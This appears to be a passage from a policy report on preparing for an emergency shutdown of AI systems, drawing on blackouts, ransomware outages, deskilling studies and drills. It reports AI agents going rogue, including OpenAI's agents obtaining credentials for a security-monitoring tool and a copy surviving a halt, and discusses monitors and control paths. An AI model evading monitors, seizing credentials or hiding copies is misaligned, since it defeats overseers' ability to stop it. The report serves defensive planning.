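Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on April 28, 2025, after a collapse that took less than 90 seconds and cut power to more than 50 million people. Power Peak Digest reports that eight isolated sections of the grid were running in Spain within three hours. Several attempts to start others failed in regions including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Electricity also came from France and Morocco. Spain's transmission grid was fully back at about 4 a.m. the next morning, more than 15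 hours after the collapse, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

Even a well-prepared black start needed help from grids that had stayed on. A country that shut down its AI systems could get similar help from models abroad, unless other countries had shut theirs down too. Exempting a few essential systems from the shutdown order in advance would be safer.

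Communications were a weak point here as well. The grid operators' own voice links kept working, but those of local distribution companies and power plants failed, which slowed the restoration. Solar installations that operators couldn't control also made some of the islands unstable. AI agents might similarly disturb a half-restored network if their owners all restarted them without coordination.

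### Which AI a shutdown would need

A shutdown would depend on AI most directly for security monitoring. OpenAI's emergency procedure starts with an alert from an AI monitor, and Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, as Scribner describes. If a shutdown order also stopped those monitors, responders would lose their best means of checking whether a copy was still running.

CrowdStrike's software also uses AI models to detect attacks, although the update that failed in 2024 did not involve them. These models run on customers' computers, so they would keep working during a shutdown of hosted services such as Claude or ChatGPT. A legal ban on all advanced AI might cover them, depending on its wording.

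Phone and internet companies are bringing AI into network automation. Xona Partners lists this among the trends that affect network reliability, and says that Canadian companies are adopting some of those trends. Companies like these would have to carry out an order to disconnect a data center from the internet. If their own AI had stopped first, they might be slower to change the right routes and more likely to cut off the wrong customer.

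Judging by the Iberian blackout, grid control depends less on AI. The emergency systems that disconnected customers to save the grid followed preset rules, and people ran the restoration, so neither would have needed a language model. Grid operators would matter to an AI shutdown mainly if officials cut the power to data centers.

Some companies already let AI agents change their code. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites news reports of agents wiping companies' code, and a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms that use AI said they used agents at least moderately. Stopping an AI system probably wouldn't require an agent to write new code, but cleaning up afterwards might. Companies would have to fix the flaws that the rogue agent had used, and those that had come to rely on coding agents would have to do so without them.

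### Defenders go off first

A shutdown order would stop AI systems whose owners obey it, including those that defend hospitals, banks and utilities, but a rogue agent on hidden hardware would keep running. In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Under a general ban, the company would have had to break the law or fight the agents with people alone.

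This dependence weakens the case for a broad shutdown when officials can't reach the dangerous system. In the decision rule for shutdowns, it reduces the share of the loss that a shutdown prevents. That share could be negative if the agent's victims lose their defences while the agent loses nothing. The case is much stronger when the order reaches the agent.

Officials could exempt defensive systems from a shutdown, but they might exempt the agent too. An exempt monitor would be safer if it ran on an older model from a different developer and could read logs and raise alerts but not change anything. It would be less useful, since it couldn't block an attack by itself.

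### A worked example

Suppose a phone company uses one AI model to answer customers, adjust its network and watch for intruders. Its engineers have a console that can stop any of these systems. The model, the network and the AI that manages the network form a loop, in which each arrow means "needs":

model → network → network manager → model

If the engineers stop the model first, the network manager stops too. The network may run for a while on its last settings, but the next serious fault could bring down both the network and the console. The engineers could then neither stop the remaining systems nor restart the model, because each part of the loop would need another part to be running first.

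To break the loop, the company could let the network run on fixed rules with staff supervising it, connect the console through a competitor's network, and give the monitor its own small model. It could then require engineers to stop a system only when everything that needs it has stopped or switched to a fallback, and to start a system only when everything it needs is running.

| System | Needs before the changes | Needs after the changes | Order of stopping | Order of restarting |
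|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | Model | Model | 1 | 3 |
| Network manager | Model | Model | 2 | 4 |
| Model | Network | Network | 3 | 2 |
| Intruder monitor | Model and network | Its own small model and the network | 4, if at all | 1 |
| Network | Network manager | Fixed rules and staff | Stays on | Stays on |
| Console | Network | A competitor's network | Stays on | Stays on |

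The network manager restarts last because a mistake there could affect everything else. If the model that manages the network is the danger, engineers may have to stop it first instead of following that order. The network would therefore have to switch to fixed rules automatically when the model stopped responding.

Chips with a dead-man switch could also create a circular dependency, because in Petrie's design they need a new licence after every blackout. If the licensing service, or the network that delivers the licences, depended on such chips, it could not start, because the chips would need licences that could not arrive until it was running. The service and the network would both have to run on ordinary chips, unless someone delivered the licences by hand.

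### What the separate paths cost

After its outage, Rogers built a separate network for managing its equipment, bought backup connections from other companies and gave its crisis staff phones or SIM cards that didn't depend on Rogers. It also decided to separate its mobile and home internet cores. *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), a set of Rogers' answers to the regulator, includes its chief executive's estimate that the separation would cost $250 million or more, presumably in Canadian dollars, or about $21 for each of the 12 million customers. The separation was still unfinished two years after the outage. The estimate doesn't cover the separate management network, which is the part most relevant to a shutdown and probably much cheaper.

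Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had global outages on November 18 and December 5, 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare then gave top priority to a programme that included removing circular dependencies and revising its "break glass" procedures, the emergency methods for getting past normal controls. The company could pause any other work that got in the way. The programme took a little over two quarters and mostly required engineers' time.

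Emergency access also weakens security. Facebook concluded that strong everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That choice is harder in an AI emergency, because slow access gives the agent more time and easy access gives it another way in. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool in July 2026, so an emergency account on the same network would have been an obvious target. Keeping the account's credentials on a physical device in a safe would protect them from software, but somebody would need a few minutes to open the safe.

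Paper contact lists are far cheaper. A list of direct numbers for data center operators, network companies, utilities and officials would still work if email and company directories did not. The main expense is keeping it current. Checking 200 numbers every quarter, at five minutes each, would take about 67 hours a year. The people on the list also need phones that will work. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication independent of public networks. They also recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

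Control paths without AI can be slow if they depend on people. In Spain, operators relied on manual switching for some of the equipment that lowers the grid's voltage. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected just before the April 2025 blackout, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. The report recommends automating the switching, which ordinary software can do without an AI model. Companies could therefore keep simple automatic controls as the fallback for fast, predictable tasks and save manual control for decisions that can wait a few minutes, provided their staff still know how to make them.

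## Running by hand: Ukraine's grid in 2015, skill loss and drills

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within six hours by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand. A society that switched off its AI systems would need many of its workers to do something similar. But investigators who praised the Ukrainian crews doubted that companies with more automation could have restored power this way.

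### Ukraine's manual switches

The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen staff passwords. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the grid. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching the cursors on their screens move as the attackers shut down one substation after another.

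The attackers also sabotaged the repair by erasing files on some computers and ruining the devices that passed commands to the substations, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an American government account based on interviews with company staff. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) compares ruining the devices to blowing up bridges, because a repaired control center would still have had no way to reach the breakers. SANS is a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC is the information-sharing center for North American electricity companies.

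Field crews therefore went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, the intrusion began at about 3:30 p.m. and disconnected 30 substations. All its customers had power again by 6:56 p.m., according to SANS.

Staff had to keep working by hand for much longer. According to a Wired article that Low (2016) reproduces, the control centers were still not fully working more than two months after the attack. The attackers had overwritten the software on critical devices at 16 substations, so the devices no longer responded to remote commands. Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. A company whose AI agent had turned against it might have the same difficulty, since it would have to make sure the agent had left nothing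 behind.

Soviet-era manual controls that remained at the substations helped the Ukrainians, according to Behr and Sobczak (2016) in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*. The controls seem to have survived mainly because nobody had replaced the old equipment. It also helped that the weather was unusually mild for December, hospitals routinely kept backup generators, and people were used to power cuts. SANS and E-ISAC rated the outage as minor on a national scale.

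SANS warned that utilities relying more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Experts in the Wired article said that many American control systems have no manual backup at all. These are specialists' judgements, with no count of how many utilities would struggle, but they fit what happened in Ukraine, where recovery depended on switches that people could operate by hand.

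SANS points out that a local network can keep delivering power without its control system, because the breakers stay as they are until something moves them. Its staff had seen many utilities lose their control systems for a time without any blackout. Many uses of AI lack this advantage. A system that answers calls or checks payments for fraud has to make a new decision every few seconds, so people or other software would have to take over at once. A system that only adjusts settings now and then could probably stop for hours with little effect.

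### Ireland's health service on paper

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), went without its normal computer systems for over four months. On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted many of its computers and demanded almost $20 million. To stop the attack from spreading, the HSE shut down its own network, which connected more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, notes that the shutdown affected every HSE system, including those the criminals had not encrypted. Some of the disruption therefore came from a deliberate emergency stop, much like one officials might order against an AI agent.

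The Stack reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. Radiotherapy stopped at five centers, and the HSE arranged private hospital care for urgent patients. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff couldn't see a patient's older images or send new ones to another hospital. Nurses and doctors went back to pen and paper, according to HHS, the US health department.

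Working on paper kept much of the service going, but it was slower and less reliable. Without the computer's prompts, staff may have left out information. Once the systems returned, staff had to type in months of notes. Some data was lost for good, and the HSE expected this to affect clinical practice for some time. A week into the outage, doctors, nurses and midwives received legal indemnity. Planners of an AI shutdown might need to offer the same, since few people want to make unfamiliar decisions without their usual tools while being personally liable for mistakes.

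The HSE needed 130 days to decrypt all its servers and restore 99% of its applications, even though the attackers released a decryption tool after one week. Restoring everything from backups, mostly disks and tapes, would have taken much longer. Hospitals where the attackers had been active first ran internal systems without internet access, then added limited internet use, and finally resumed normal use. Each stage gave investigators a chance to find anything they had missed before it could spread.

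The HSE spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on equipment and other investment because of the attack in 2021. The €51 million total leaves out hospitals run by voluntary organisations. It also leaves out most of the cost of working by hand, because the HSE couldn't say how much staff time went into keeping paper records and copying them back into its computers. Nobody estimated the cost of the cancelled care either. Covid-19 was also causing cancellations, and the auditor thought the two effects were hard to separate. The published figure therefore mostly covers repairing computers, and it would be a poor guide to how much a long AI shutdown might harm patients.

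### Skill loss among doctors, pilots and programmers

The Ukrainian crews and most Irish hospital staff still knew how to work without their systems. People who rely on AI for years might lose that skill, and the most direct test so far has been of doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

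Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, treats this as a reason for further research, not as proof of skill loss, because other changes can affect a before-and-after comparison. Workload rose, for example, from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382, with and without AI, in the later one, so busier doctors may have missed more.

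A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured skill as the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

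| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI and seem to have kept part of the gain. But the three with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the AI to teach lasting skill, but the gain almost disappeared once they allowed for differences between doctors.

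For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the loss in the Polish study, though its best estimate is a much smaller change. Given that uncertainty and the different measures used, the two results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both studies cover only months of AI use, while a society considering a shutdown in the 2030s would want to know the effects of years of use.

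Learning with AI may affect skill differently from using it after training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who started their training with AI performed better later. This is weak evidence because the study included only six doctors and relied on old records.

An experiment with programmers points the other way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz straight after the tasks, and those who worked without one averaged 67%. The quiz measured what people had learned, not how well they would cope at work months later. The result still suggests a risk to people who enter a profession after AI has taken over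 its routine tasks.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing a failed instrument.

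If the same holds for AI, the staff who take over after a shutdown may find the individual tasks familiar but struggle to keep track of the whole job. For example, a programmer could still write code but might not know how a large system fits together if an agent had written most of it.

### Enough people to take over

An organisation can keep its skills and still lack the staff to use them. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, with about 106,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers they found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The radiologists could return to reading every scan without AI. But if a screening programme had cut its staff in line with the workload, each remaining radiologist would have to read about 79% more scans once the AI was shut down. The programme would have to postpone appointments or have one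 radiologist read scans that would normally go to two.

It's harder to say how much work across the economy would stop. The Deloitte survey that Jackson cites found that about a quarter of firms used agents at least moderately, but it covered only firms that already used AI, so the share of all firms is presumably lower. Only one in five of the firms surveyed said they had mature arrangements for governing agents. Frequent use also doesn't imply dependence. One company might use an agent every day and lose little without it, while another might use one only at the end of the month but be unable to close its accounts without it.

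Most organisations could probably return to older methods today, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and the staff who did the same work without it are often still there. Outages so far have been brief enough for many users to wait. A faulty server update disrupted ChatGPT for much of June 10, 2025, and the Cloudflare failure that November cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for a few hours. These outages are weak evidence of how organisations would cope with a shutdown lasting weeks, in which postponed work would pile up and customers would go elsewhere.

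Small companies may be the most exposed. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that they are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large companies can afford a wider range. Gary Barlet of Illumio advised organisations to avoid relying on a single provider. Using several providers would help if customers lost access to one model, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in 2026, but not if officials halted all the leading models together.

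### What existing drills test

Electricity companies and hospitals already practise for emergencies. The E-ISAC runs GridEx, a North American exercise held every two years since 2011, in which utilities and officials respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. Participants decide what they would do while the real power stays on. This tests whether people know whom to call and what authority they have, but it can't reveal faulty equipment, such as a manual switch that has rusted in place.

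Hospitals practise under more realistic conditions. American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme, must test their emergency plans at least twice a year, though they may choose a flood or a mass-casualty incident instead of a computer failure. Many also practise "downtime", when the records system is off and staff use paper. Planned maintenance lets them do this with real patients, but it usually lasts hours, compared with 130 days for the Irish outage, and tends to happen at night, when fewer decisions are needed.

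After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC recommended that utilities rehearse cutting off remote access and separating their control systems from other networks. They also recommended planning to disable whole sections of automated control and run by hand. CISA further advised assuming, when planning for safe operation or shutdown, that the control system is actively working against the people using it. This advice applies directly to AI. A drill that follows it can't rely on the AI's own reports of what it is doing, or on contact lists and instructions stored where an AI agent could change them.

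### What an AI shutdown drill would measure

The Ukrainian and Irish cases suggest what to record in a drill.

| Measure | Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | Irish health service, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | None, since the attackers disabled the controls | The HSE shut down its network on the day of the attack |
| Functions kept | Hospitals with their own generators | X-rays within each hospital, paper records, urgent radiotherapy in private hospitals |
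| Time to restore essential service | 3 to 6 hours | Varied by service |
| Time to normal working | Months | 130 days |

The time to stop should be measured from the first alarm until someone confirms that nothing is still running. By that measure, Control Room would take longer than its 35 seconds, and OpenAI's July halt was not complete until the company found the copy it had overlooked.

The share of functions kept should be weighted by importance, because a hospital that keeps 95% of its systems but loses the one that checks drug doses hasn't done well. Managers would have to decide beforehand which functions matter most and how long each can wait. Guccione's advice to ITPro similarly starts with an inventory of the AI models a company uses, the processes that depend on them and the data they can reach.

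Recovery continues after the AI is back on. Suppose a claims office loses its AI for five working days and handles 60% of its usual work during that time. It falls two days' work behind. If it can then process claims 10% faster than new ones arrive, it needs another 20 working days to catch up. A drill that ended when the AI came back would miss 20 of the 25 working days it takes to return to normal.

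The problems a drill reveals also depend on how long it lasts. An hour is enough to test the switch, and a day will usually expose a missing password or a form that nobody has printed. Tired staff, backlogs and errors in handwritten records take a week or more to appear. Most organisations couldn't go a week without AI, but they could switch off one department's systems at a time and combine the results. This would miss failures that happen only when every department needs the same people or phone lines at once, so an occasional wider test would still be worthwhile.

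Few companies seem ready for even the first hour of an emergency. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey, published in July 2026, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

Exercises about AI emergencies have so far mostly tested decisions. The players in RAND's rogue-AI exercise and the European sessions debated what to unplug but did not unplug anything. OpenAI's 11-day pause in the autumn came closer to a shutdown drill because it stopped real work, though the company's customers barely noticed. A wider rehearsal, like the American exercises that grounded civil aircraft in the early 1960s, could begin with government agencies, which can switch off their own systems without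 a new law.

Staff can mistake a drill for an emergency. Hawaii's false missile alert began as an unannounced drill, so staff need a reliable way to tell the two apart. But advance notice makes the results look better than they should, because people print the forms and cancel their holidays. One solution is to tell staff the month of the drill but not the day. Organisers should also keep the date out of any system an AI agent can read if they want to know how the agent behaves when stopped without warning.

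### Why readiness wears away

Keeping a fallback costs money every year, and most years it isn't needed. Suppose manual procedures and drills cost a company $1 million a year and would save it $80 million in a long AI shutdown, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected saving is $1.6 million a year, so preparing is worthwhile. But there is about an 82% chance of no shutdown in ten years, in which case a competitor that didn't prepare would have saved $10 million, which it could have used to cut prices. Managers who are judged on yearly results have even less reason to prepare.

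The Irish health service, the HSE, shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to be unprepared. Its internal auditors reported outdated software in 2018 and weak backup arrangements in 2019. Management accepted their recommendations and the HSE acknowledged the weaknesses in its annual statements, but it still had only limited monitoring of its network when it was attacked. The consultants' review of the attack made 83 main recommendations. The HSE had fully carried out three by June 2022, though many would take years. It first estimated that the improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years, roughly 13 times what it had spent on the attack in 2021.

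Jackson argues that readiness can be a competitive advantage. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business, and thinks the benefit left after their costs is what matters. A firm or country that adopts AI later but handles incidents better could therefore overtake one that adopted it first. Whether he is right depends on how often incidents happen. If the yearly chance in the example were 20% instead of 2%, the unprepared competitor would have only about an 11% chance of avoiding an incident for ten years, and customers would soon notice which companies stayed open. Frequent small failures might therefore keep companies prepared to stop a single agent. A society-wide shutdown would be rare, so competition would do the least to prepare companies for it. Governments already deal with a similar problem by requiring hospitals to have backup generators.

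The US Navy recovered a skill it had let go. The Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the mid-2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed the lessons in 2015, largely because of concern that an enemy could disable or jam the satellites. Navigating by the stars is much less accurate than using satellites, but a ship in the open ocean can manage with a position that is off by a mile or two.

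The Navy had some advantages over a company trying to relearn a job it had given to an AI system. It doesn't compete for customers, so a few extra hours of teaching did it little harm. The method had also survived elsewhere, because international rules still required merchant officers to learn it, and the textbooks and instruments were easy to obtain. If every firm in an industry gave up its manual procedures within the same few years, there might be no one left who could teach those procedures.
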